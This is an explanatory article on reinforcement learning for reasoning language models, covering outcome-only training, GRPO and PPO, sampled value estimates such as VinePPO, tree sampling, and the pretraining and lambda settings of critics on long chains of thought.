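# Value functions and off-policy reinforcement learning for training reasoning models

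## Outcome-only training and what a value function adds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is now central to training reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before answering. In the usual method, called outcome-only training, the model attempts a problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answer, and every word of the attempt receives the same credit or blame.

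Outcome-only training works. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and a correct output format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so any refinement has to beat a simple method that is already effective. Classical reinforcement learning would suggest adding a value function, which estimates how likely a half-written solution is to end in a correct answer. This estimate could be used in training to distinguish the good steps of an attempt from the bad ones. Whether adding a value function is worthwhile for language models is unsettled. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods without a value function as the practical default and the role of the alternatives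 as still open.

### Writing a solution as a sequence of decisions

Researchers fit text generation into reinforcement learning by treating each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a decision. The state at each decision is the prefix, which consists of the problem and the solution written so far. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model itself, which gives a probability to each possible next token $a$ at a prefix $s$. Choosing a token only appends it to the prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A rollout is one complete solution. The reward is zero at every token until the rollout ends, when the checker assigns the outcome reward $R$, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

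Outcome-only training gives a model very little feedback for the number of decisions it makes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical rollouts at about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, and each of those rollouts receives a single right-or-wrong judgment.

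The value of a prefix is the reward to expect if the policy carries on from there. (Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general definition, an expected sum of rewards over all later steps; with one reward at the end the sum has one term.) For a prefix $s_t$, with $s_0$ the bare problem,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

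With 0/1 rewards, $V$ is the policy's probability of success from the current prefix. $Q$, the action value, is the same probability once the policy has chosen token $a_t$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. All three depend on the policy, since a strong model may succeed from a prefix where a weak one would almost always fail.

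Since appending a token has only one possible result, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals the value of the next prefix, and the advantage is just a change in value:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If we define the value of a finished rollout as its reward, the formula also covers the last token. The advantages along a rollout then sum to $R - V(s_0)$, because the intermediate values cancel.

For example, a problem might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. The answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, because 33 of the numbers are multiples of 3, 20 are multiples of 5, and 6 are multiples of both. Suppose the policy solves this problem half the time, so the value at the start is 0.5, and one of its failed rollouts has four steps.

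1. The model correctly finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The success probability rises to 0.6.
2. It asserts that no number is on both lists, so adding the two counts is enough. This is wrong, and the probability drops to 0.1.
3. It adds 33 and 20 and gets 53. The sum is right and changes nothing; there is still a 0.1 chance that the model will notice the overlap.
4. It answers 53, and the probability is 0.

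The changes in value are +0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1, which sum to −0.5. Most of the drop occurs at step 2. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *VinePPO* when they estimated such changes on a set of competition problems, where most steps barely affected the chance of success.

### From advantages to an update

A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward. That direction is

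$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term points towards parameters that make token $a_t$ more likely at prefix $s_t$. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude determines how far. The true advantages are unknown, so the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

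REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward $R$. This is right on average but noisy, and with 0/1 rewards it only ever raises the probabilities of sampled tokens. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the reward. Any baseline that depends on the prefix but not on the token chosen there leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the next-token probabilities sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. But it does affect the noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting by the true advantage, which amounts to using the value as the baseline, gives almost the lowest possible variance.

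**GRPO**, short for group relative policy optimization and introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its baseline by brute force. For each problem it samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives every token of rollout $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group mean estimates $V(s_0)$, the success rate on the bare problem. DeepSeek-R1's developers used groups of 16. If eight of 16 rollouts on the counting problem succeed, the mean is 0.5, and before the division every token of the failed rollout above gets −0.5: the correct counting, the blunder and the sound addition alike. (The division makes it −1.)

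GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is contentious. It raises the advantage of a single correct rollout among 16 from 0.94 to 3.87. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the scaling as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for success rate $p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The original objective also divides by the length of each rollout, so a long wrong solution takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a drift towards longer incorrect responses to bias in this objective and proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. That leaves the mean-centred reward $r_i - \mathrm{mean}$, the easiest form to compare with changes in value.

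**PPO**, proximal policy optimization, deals with a separate danger, that of updating too far on one batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated plain policy-gradient steps on the same rollouts often wreck the policy. Their remedy uses the importance ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, and maximises

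$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Take a token that had probability 0.30 at sampling time, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.24. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a token with negative advantage has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still lowers its probability.

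On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. Those policies were tiny networks, so the result supports clipping in general more than any particular $\epsilon$ for a language model. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and usually adds a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy, which is a fixed copy of the model.

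PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic, a network $\hat V$ that learns to predict the value of each prefix by minimising the squared error against what actually happened. The usual way to turn these predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, the subject of the 2015 work on continuous control. It starts from the predicted change in value at each token and sums the later changes with shrinking weights:

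$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

As is common for language models, late rewards are not discounted, and the value of a finished rollout is again its reward. At $\lambda = 0$ only the change in estimated value at that token counts, which has low variance but includes every error in the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to $R - \hat V(s_t)$, which is right on average even with a poor critic but has all the randomness of the rest of the rollout. Intermediate settings of $\lambda$ trade critic error against variance, and choosing one is difficult when the critic is flawed and the text is long.

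Applied to the counting example, with each step as one decision and a critic that happens to be perfect, the estimators give the following.

| Step | Value afterwards | GAE, λ = 0 (change in value) | GAE, λ = 1 | Outcome-only, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts both lists correctly | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2. Ignores the overlap | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3. Adds 33 and 20 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
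| 4. Answers 53 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At $\lambda = 1$, step 1 gets an advantage of −0.5 even with a perfect critic, because the critic supplies only the baseline and the later mistake still counts against step 1. To credit step 1 for its own effect, training has to rely on the critic's value estimate for the prefix that ends with step 1.

### Blame for the wrong steps

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's credit is uniform within a rollout, and they treat this as its main weakness for multi-step reasoning. With one reward at the end, the return from every position is the same $r_i$, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean everywhere. The uniformity depends on both the outcome reward, which they blame, and a baseline that is computed once, from the problem alone, and applied to every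 later prefix. The $\lambda = 1$ column shows that the outcome reward is not enough, since it also uses only the final reward but its values differ from step to step.

According to *InT* (2026), outcome-only training may discourage correct steps that occur in failed attempts and reinforce spurious steps that occur in successful ones.

Although the −0.5 on step 1 is wrong for this rollout, such estimates are right on average. Of all rollouts that pass through the same correct first step, 60% succeed and receive +0.5 and 40% fail and receive −0.5, so the mean is +0.1, the true advantage. But a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so it takes 24 rollouts through that prefix to bring the standard error down to 0.1, the size of the signal. The 16 rollouts in a group all start from the problem rather than from the end of step 1, and long solutions soon diverge, so few are likely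 to share that prefix. Similar steps recur across many problems, and the network generalizes between them, which is presumably why outcome-only training works as well as it does, but it still needs many rollouts.

Sampling more rollouts per group may not make credit assignment much finer. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems with groups of two, four and eight, and found that the gradient contributions of the rollouts in a group spanned only about two effective directions at every group size. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave better estimates of those directions. These results come from one small model on easy problems, so they may not carry over to long solutions.

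### Problems that give no signal

If every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, despite using all the compute allotted to generating the rollouts. Removing the baseline does not help, because the rewards themselves are zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for REINFORCE, GRPO and a similar method whose baseline is the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. Advantages are also zero when every rollout succeeds, but the model has less left to learn from those problems.

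If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ rollouts in a group fail is $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives 0.028 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.185 at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.01$, the formula gives 0.85. Hard problems, from which the model could learn most, therefore usually provide no training signal. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set, even with 16 tries at each problem.

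*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-failed problems in a batch and the model's performance across training checkpoints. This is weaker evidence that all-failed problems harm training than its size suggests, since a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness. A common fix is the dynamic sampling of *DAPO* (2025), which keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed results, so that every group contributes to the gradient. In the paper's experiments, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner. However, the method discards all-failed problems, along with any useful information in their rollouts.

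A value function can recover some of the training signal that is lost when every rollout fails. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of solving some problem, and one of 16 failed rollouts contained an insight that raised the chance to 20% before an algebra slip brought it back to zero. Outcome-only training assigns zero credit to every step of that rollout. The value changes by +0.19 at the insight and −0.20 at the slip, and an accurate value estimate at the prefix between the two steps is enough to detect both changes. But if the policy cannot succeed from any prefix it ever reaches, every value is zero and even a perfect critic provides no signal. Then the only thing that can help is putting the model in a state it would not have reached by itself.

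### Using a rollout more than once

On-policy learning uses only rollouts from the current policy and discards them after the update. Off-policy learning can also use rollouts from a different policy, such as an older version of the model or another model altogether. These often come from a replay buffer, which stores past rollouts for use in more than one update. In practice, on-policy training can also use slightly outdated rollouts. In the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, each round of generation produced 8,192 rollouts, which were split into 16 batches for training, so the policy had already been updated 15 times by the time it trained on the last batch. Yang and colleagues still count PPO and GRPO as on-policy, because their ratios correct only for this small drift within a round.

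Using each batch of rollouts for more than one update saves time, because generating rollouts is slow. A model has to generate a rollout token by token, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. A few very long rollouts can also hold up a whole batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generation takes roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter responses, generation took 49% of the time, and 58% with longer chains of thought. If generation takes 70% of the time, using each batch for two updates instead of one would cut the average time per update by 35%. If it takes 49%, the cut would be about a quarter.

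This saving holds only if the model learns about as much from the second update as from the first. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a given quality, which is the right test because an update on stale data may use few resources but improve the model very little. Rollouts from an older policy over-represent text that it was more likely to produce than the current policy is. Weighting by importance ratios can correct this on average, but the weights are noisy, and the noise compounds over thousands of tokens. Methods that learn values can sometimes avoid the ratios by training on equations that the correct values must satisfy regardless of which policy wrote the text. This is a second possible benefit of a value function, separate from better credit assignment within a rollout.

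Both uses require information about value. One source is a trained critic, as in PPO, which is a second network that predicts the outcome from the prefix alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the critic is usually about as large as the policy. Another source is sampled continuations, which need no second network. In the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, the policy finishes the same prefix several times, and the share of correct endings estimates the prefix's value. A third source is an intervention, which corrects one step of a failed rollout and continues from the corrected step. This shows how much the outcome depended on that step without estimating the value of every prefix.

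## Measuring the value of a partial solution by sampling continuations

The most direct way to measure how promising a half-written solution is, is to have the model finish it several times. The procedure stops a rollout at a prefix $s$, samples $K$ separate continuations from the policy, and takes the share that end in a correct answer:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

Averaging the results of randomly sampled continuations gives a Monte Carlo estimate of a partial solution's value. Language models suit this method unusually well because they can restart from any prefix when given its text, whereas a robot cannot return to the middle of a fall.

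The average reward is an unbiased estimate of $V(s)$, even for $K = 1$, because every continuation comes from the current policy and each reward $R_k$ therefore has expected value $V(s)$ by definition. After an update, the old average still estimates the value under the old policy. A different sampling temperature or a tighter length limit also changes the value being estimated.

### How many continuations an estimate needs

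With 0/1 rewards and a true success probability $p$, the standard error of a value estimated from $K$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p = 0.5$, it is about 0.17 for nine continuations and 0.04 for 128. The error is smaller when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For example, it is about 0.07 at $p = 0.05$ with nine continuations.

Credit assignment requires the difference between two neighbouring values, which is harder to measure than either value because the variances of two independent estimates add and the true difference is usually small. Near $p = 0.5$, the difference has a standard error of 0.24 with nine continuations at each end. In the counting problem from the previous section, the blunder at step 2 lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1, a drop of 2.6 standard errors, which nine continuations at each end would usually reveal. The correct first step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, which is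 less than half a standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, the size of that increase, takes about 50 continuations at each end.

Neighbouring steps also share the value estimate at the boundary between them. If that estimate is too high by chance, the earlier step gets too much credit and the later step gets too little, by the same amount.

Estimating only the direction of a change in value takes fewer samples than estimating its size. *ForkGRPO* (2026) reports a test on school-level word problems with a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes. The sign of the estimated change matched the sign from a 32-continuation reference 74.4% of the time with two continuations, 84.1% with four, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with 16. These figures probably overstate the accuracy, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations as the reference.

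Very low values cannot be distinguished with small samples. If the policy succeeds from a prefix 1% of the time, nine continuations will all fail in 91% of cases. At a 20% success rate, they will all fail in only 13% of cases, so sampling would probably detect an insight that raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 20%.

Estimates for single tokens are the least reliable. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared the success rates of continuations sampled after a token and after its most likely alternative, at points where the model gave the two nearly equal probability. Running an identical batch of requests twice, with the same random seeds, changed the sign of 9–23% of the estimates (counting zero as a separate sign and excluding estimates that were always zero), because rounding on the GPU depends on how the software groups requests. Reprocessing the prefix,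 as most methods do, raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points compared with resuming from the model's saved internal state. GPU routines whose rounding does not depend on grouping removed the disagreement entirely. The errors average out to about zero, so they do little harm to a training update over many tokens. They matter more when "critical tokens" are selected by a threshold, because the selected set changes considerably.

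### VinePPO

By 2024 GRPO had dropped the critic and still worked well, which suggested that fine credit assignment might matter little for language models. Kazemnejad and colleagues offered another explanation, that the critics were too inaccurate to provide it. They released VinePPO in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It keeps PPO's update and replaces the critic with sampling:

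1. The policy writes eight rollouts, of at most 1,024 tokens, for each of 64 problems.
2. A script splits each rollout into steps. It cuts school-level word problems at line breaks. For competition problems it also cuts at punctuation outside formulas, and it tries to divide any piece longer than 100 characters at a natural break such as an equals sign.
3. At each boundary the policy samples nine continuations, and the share of correct endings becomes the value.
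4. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage.
5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy on the original rollouts. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and training then discards them.

The researchers tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt.

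| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The small model's score on MATH rose with the number of continuations per boundary, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation was better than using the critic, which gave 18.1%.

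Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gap between PPO and VinePPO to the quality of the value estimates, but the two runs also differ in $\lambda$. Their PPO used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting in their search between 0.95 and 1, whereas VinePPO's advantages correspond to $\lambda = 0$. Accurate values make $\lambda = 0$ usable, so the gain is still evidence that they help, but part of it may come from removing the noise of the final outcome from the advantages.

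Sampling lengthened each training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the small model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best MATH accuracy 3.0 times faster in total time with the small model and 1.51 times faster with the larger one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer steps. For the small model, 9 times fewer steps that each took 4.75 times as long would give a speed-up of 1.9 rather than 3.0, so the steps before VinePPO matched PPO's accuracy must have been faster than average.

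To test the critic, the researchers sampled 256 continuations at each step and treated their average result as the true value. For the 7B model on MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average and VinePPO's by 0.03. GRPO's group mean, used as the value of every prefix, was off by 0.15, so the critic was only modestly better than no critic. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank because fewer remaining steps could change the outcome. In a harder test, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave the best one its highest value. For most of training, the critic identified the best step at a rate near chance.

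Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, had not revealed this weakness. It measures the share of the variation in true values that the critic's predictions capture, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. A critic can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones and still be unable to rank two continuations of the same solution.

### Measuring at fewer places

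VinePPO places step boundaries according to the layout of the text, and many of them separate prefixes with almost the same value. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence instead. Where the policy gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, it is unlikely to choose a different token, so the value can hardly change. The method marks every token whose probability is below 0.9 and ends a segment after every five marked tokens. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and applies the segment's advantage only to the marked tokens.

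On GSM8K, RhoMath 1.1B reached 56.7% this way, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. The method also took less time to generate text than VinePPO. Ending a segment after every two marked tokens was only slightly better than ending one after every five, but ending one after every 100 was much worse. So moderately coarse segments seem to give most of the benefit.

However, much of the gain over GRPO doesn't require value estimates. When Guo and colleagues restricted GRPO's own update to the marked tokens, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. Sampled values add 3.1 points when both methods use that restriction and 9.3 points when neither does.

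One way to reduce compute is to guess where the decisive step is and measure only there. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model as a judge to compare several rollouts and pick one segment that may have decided the outcome, then samples continuations only at that segment's two ends. Sampling can show that the judge picked an unimportant segment, but it cannot find a decisive one that the judge overlooked. A related approach returns to a suspected error and trains on a corrected step.

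### Growing a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after counting the correct ones, while tree sampling also trains on them. In Guo and colleagues' version, the policy samples six openings of fixed length, extends each in six ways, and completes each of the resulting 36 prefixes in six ways, for a total of 216 complete rollouts. The value of a branch is the average success of the rollouts that descend from it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of its siblings.

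When rollouts share a prefix, it only has to be generated once. If the three levels divide the solution evenly, the tree takes as many tokens as 86 separate solutions. The tree saves less when it branches early. In the experiments on longer reasoning, the first two levels were 600 tokens each, so on a 23,000-token solution all branching would be over by token 1,200, and the tree would save only 5% of the tokens.

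Guo and colleagues used this tree to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared it with a model trained with GRPO on 500 MATH problems. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per solution, the tree-trained model solved 73.6% and the GRPO model 62.0%. The figures were 82.8% and 75.2% at 4,000 tokens, and 84.8% and 84.0% at 32,000. Before this training, the model already solved 83.8% at 32,000 tokens, so it mostly learned to reach its answers within a short limit.

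*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches where the policy is least certain. It samples six complete solutions per problem, finds the two tokens in each solution that the policy gave the lowest probability, and samples two new endings from each of those points. This yields 30 rollouts using roughly as many tokens as 16 independent ones. In a test of the search alone, at least one rollout was correct on 56.9% of problems, against 54.8% with random branch points and 52.4% with independent rollouts. The value at a branch point may be estimated from as few as three endings, which gives a standard error of up to 0.29.

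With a 14-billion-parameter model, TreeRL averaged 44.5% over six mathematics and coding tests, compared with 41.6% for training on independent rollouts. But when Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 tree rollouts, the same number as in the independent baseline, the average fell to about 41.3%. This suggests that the advantage came largely from having more rollouts to train on. Generating the tree rollouts also took about twice as long, because the second round of sampling has to wait for the first.

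Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as a Compass*, reran TreeRL on two reasoning models and found almost no benefit over GRPO. TreeRL scored 55.1% against GRPO's 55.0% on the smaller model and 66.9% against 66.3% on the larger. Their own method, which branches at early steps that receive high attention scores from later text, reached 57.2% and 68.7%. Those gains also include the effects of skipping easy problems and filling every batch with rollouts that have non-zero advantages. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) lists other refinements, including reusing cached computation for shared prefixes and pruning branches that repeat each other.

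### The cost for one long solution

Suppose a solution has $L$ tokens and the boundaries cut it into $n$ equal parts. A continuation from an average boundary has half the solution left to write, so $K$ continuations at each of the $n-1$ internal boundaries cost

$$\frac{K(n-1)L}{2} \text{ tokens.}$$

The value at the start requires no extra sampling, since the other rollouts on the same problem provide it. If steps have a fixed length, $n$ grows in proportion to $L$, so the compute grows with the square of $L$. Hou and colleagues raise this objection to VinePPO.

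The table applies this to a solution of 23,000 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME. It assumes a continuation is as long as the text it replaces. The times are based on 30,000 tokens per second, the top speed that Kazemnejad and colleagues reached with a 7B model on eight H100 GPUs. These times are underestimates, because generation slows as the text gets longer.

| Where to sample | Extra tokens per solution | Equivalent in whole solutions | Time for 512 solutions |
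|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 tokens, K = 9 | 23.7 million | 1,030 | 112 hours |
| Ten equal segments, K = 9 | 930,000 | 40 | 4.4 hours |
| Two boundaries near the middle, K = 9 | 207,000 | 9 | 1 hour |
| One cut at 90%, K = 8 | 18,400 | 0.8 | 5 minutes |

Generating the 512 solutions themselves takes about 6.5 minutes at that speed. VinePPO's setting required far less compute because its solutions were short. A typical MATH solution has about eight steps, so the formula gives 32 extra solutions of at most 1,024 tokens each. For solutions as long as those of current reasoning models, measuring every step would take days per update.

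The method in the last row comes from *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026). It cuts each rollout once, after 90% of its reasoning, samples eight continuations from that point, and uses their average result as the reward for the whole rollout. This corrects for lucky and unlucky endings but does not identify which steps were good or bad. Lucky and unlucky endings were common: among short, correct rollouts on hard problems, continuations from the 90% mark succeeded only 74% of the time. When the reasoning scored well but the original answer was wrong, the method also replaces the rollout with one of its correct continuations.

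Starting from a 30-billion-parameter model, Qian and colleagues reached 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 91.5% for GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. GRPO with 128 rollouts used eight times as much compute and reached 91.9%, so the extra compute alone does not explain the gain. Sampling only two continuations gave 94.6%. Cutting the reasoning in its first quarter made the model worse than before training, and cutting it at 99% gave 90.6%, since by then the text often contains the answer. The size of the gain is uncertain because the AIME has only 30 problems and the researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its scores on the same tests. With a second model, the gain on the 2026 AIME was only one point.

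### Training signal or yardstick

Sampling suits training when continuations are short, either because the solutions are short or because the cut comes late, and when only a few boundaries need estimates. Its advantages over a critic are that its estimates always match the current policy and that it needs no second network, which saves 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7B model according to Kazemnejad and colleagues. For long solutions with many steps, sampling usually takes too much compute to be practical.

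Sampling is a practical way to check other estimators on solutions of any length, because it only has to be done once on a small set of prefixes. At the speed above, sampling 256 continuations at each of the nine internal boundaries of a 23,000-token solution would take about a day for 100 solutions. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled values in this way to check whether critics predict the direction of changes in value. In one example, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the success probability by 0.992, while the critic predicted a slight rise. The paper also reports results for only the changes that are large enough relative to the sampling noise, so that the critic is not penalized for disagreeing with random variation.

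Stored estimates can also serve as labels for training a model that scores individual steps. These labels are specific to the policy that wrote the continuations, so they become less accurate as training changes that policy.

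## Training a critic on long chains of thought

A trained critic can estimate the value of every prefix in one pass over the text, so it remains practical for long solutions, where sampling continuations at every step becomes impractical. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by a value head, a small layer that outputs a single number. This network is easy to build, but it is hard to make it accurate before the policy starts to learn from it and to keep it accurate as the policy changes. Its accuracy depends on the critic's starting weights, its pretraining, the choice of $\lambda$ and how it learns alongside the policy.

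### A critic that shortens the answers

Researchers who applied PPO to long chains of thought at first kept two practices from training chatbots on human preferences. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) showed that this setup fails. Soon after training began, a 32-billion-parameter model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO ended at 5.6% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for VC-PPO, the paper's corrected version.

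The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favor shorter responses. Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening to the advantages, which were systematically higher for tokens near the start of a response. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predicted value therefore rises as the response grows, even if the reasoning has not improved.

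Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at every prefix, but the critic's estimate climbs from 0.2 at the start to 0.5 at the end. At $\lambda = 1$, the average advantage is +0.3 for the first token and zero for the last. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens this bias but does not remove it, because each rise in the estimate still counts as an advantage. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and so produced shorter responses. With an accurate critic, the average advantage is zero at every position, so a plot of average advantage against position can reveal the bias before the responses shrink.

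Starting the critic from the policy's own weights avoids the reward model's bias, but the new critic still knows nothing about values. Its explained variance shows this. Computed from observed rewards instead of true values, the measure is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A critic that always predicts the same number scores zero, and a negative score means the critic's predictions add noise. Even a perfect critic scores below 1, because it cannot predict the policy's future random choices.

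In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) initialized a critic from a 4-billion-parameter policy and trained it alone for only ten steps before updating the policy. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on problems that required a programming tool. It reached zero at about step 30 on mathematics and step 36 on tool use, and the policy trailed one trained with GRPO for the first few hundred steps. Bai and colleagues attribute this lag to the untrained critic. The timing supports their explanation for tool use, but on mathematics the gap in training accuracy opened only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive, so the critic's poor start may not be the whole explanation.

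### Pretraining on a fixed policy

VC-PPO trains the critic by itself before the policy changes at all:

1. Freeze the policy and keep sampling responses from it.
2. Train the critic to predict the final reward of each response from every prefix.
3. Continue until the critic's loss and explained variance level off, then save the critic and start later runs from it.

The critic's loss during pretraining fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and only later learned which tokens were promising, so a short warm-up would miss the more useful learning. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME problems with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. They suspect the 150-step critic overfit, although a five-point difference on a few dozen problems is weak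 evidence of that.

With a pretrained critic, the advantages no longer favoured early tokens and response length did not collapse. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later recipe from the same company, ByteDance, tested removing each of seven changes to PPO. Removing critic pretraining reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME the most, from 60% to 11%. As in the earlier collapse, the responses became short and the model began to answer without reasoning.

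Other methods warm up the critic while the policy is also being trained. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent whose developers trained the policy and critic together for one pass over the data, then kept the critic and restarted the policy. Bai and colleagues skip separate pretraining and begin with several rollouts per problem. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict how far each reward will differ from the group's mean. Once the critic's explained variance and its ranking of the group's responses pass set thresholds, training switches permanently to the critic's advantages.

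### Choosing lambda

Standard PPO uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. The target for a prefix is the critic's current estimate plus the advantage, $\hat V(s_t) + \hat A_t$. For a prefix $n$ tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^n$ in this target, and the remaining weight goes to the critic's own predictions for later prefixes. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and $n = 100$, the reward's weight is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the targets for almost all prefixes therefore depend on the critic's own predictions and hardly at all on the outcome.

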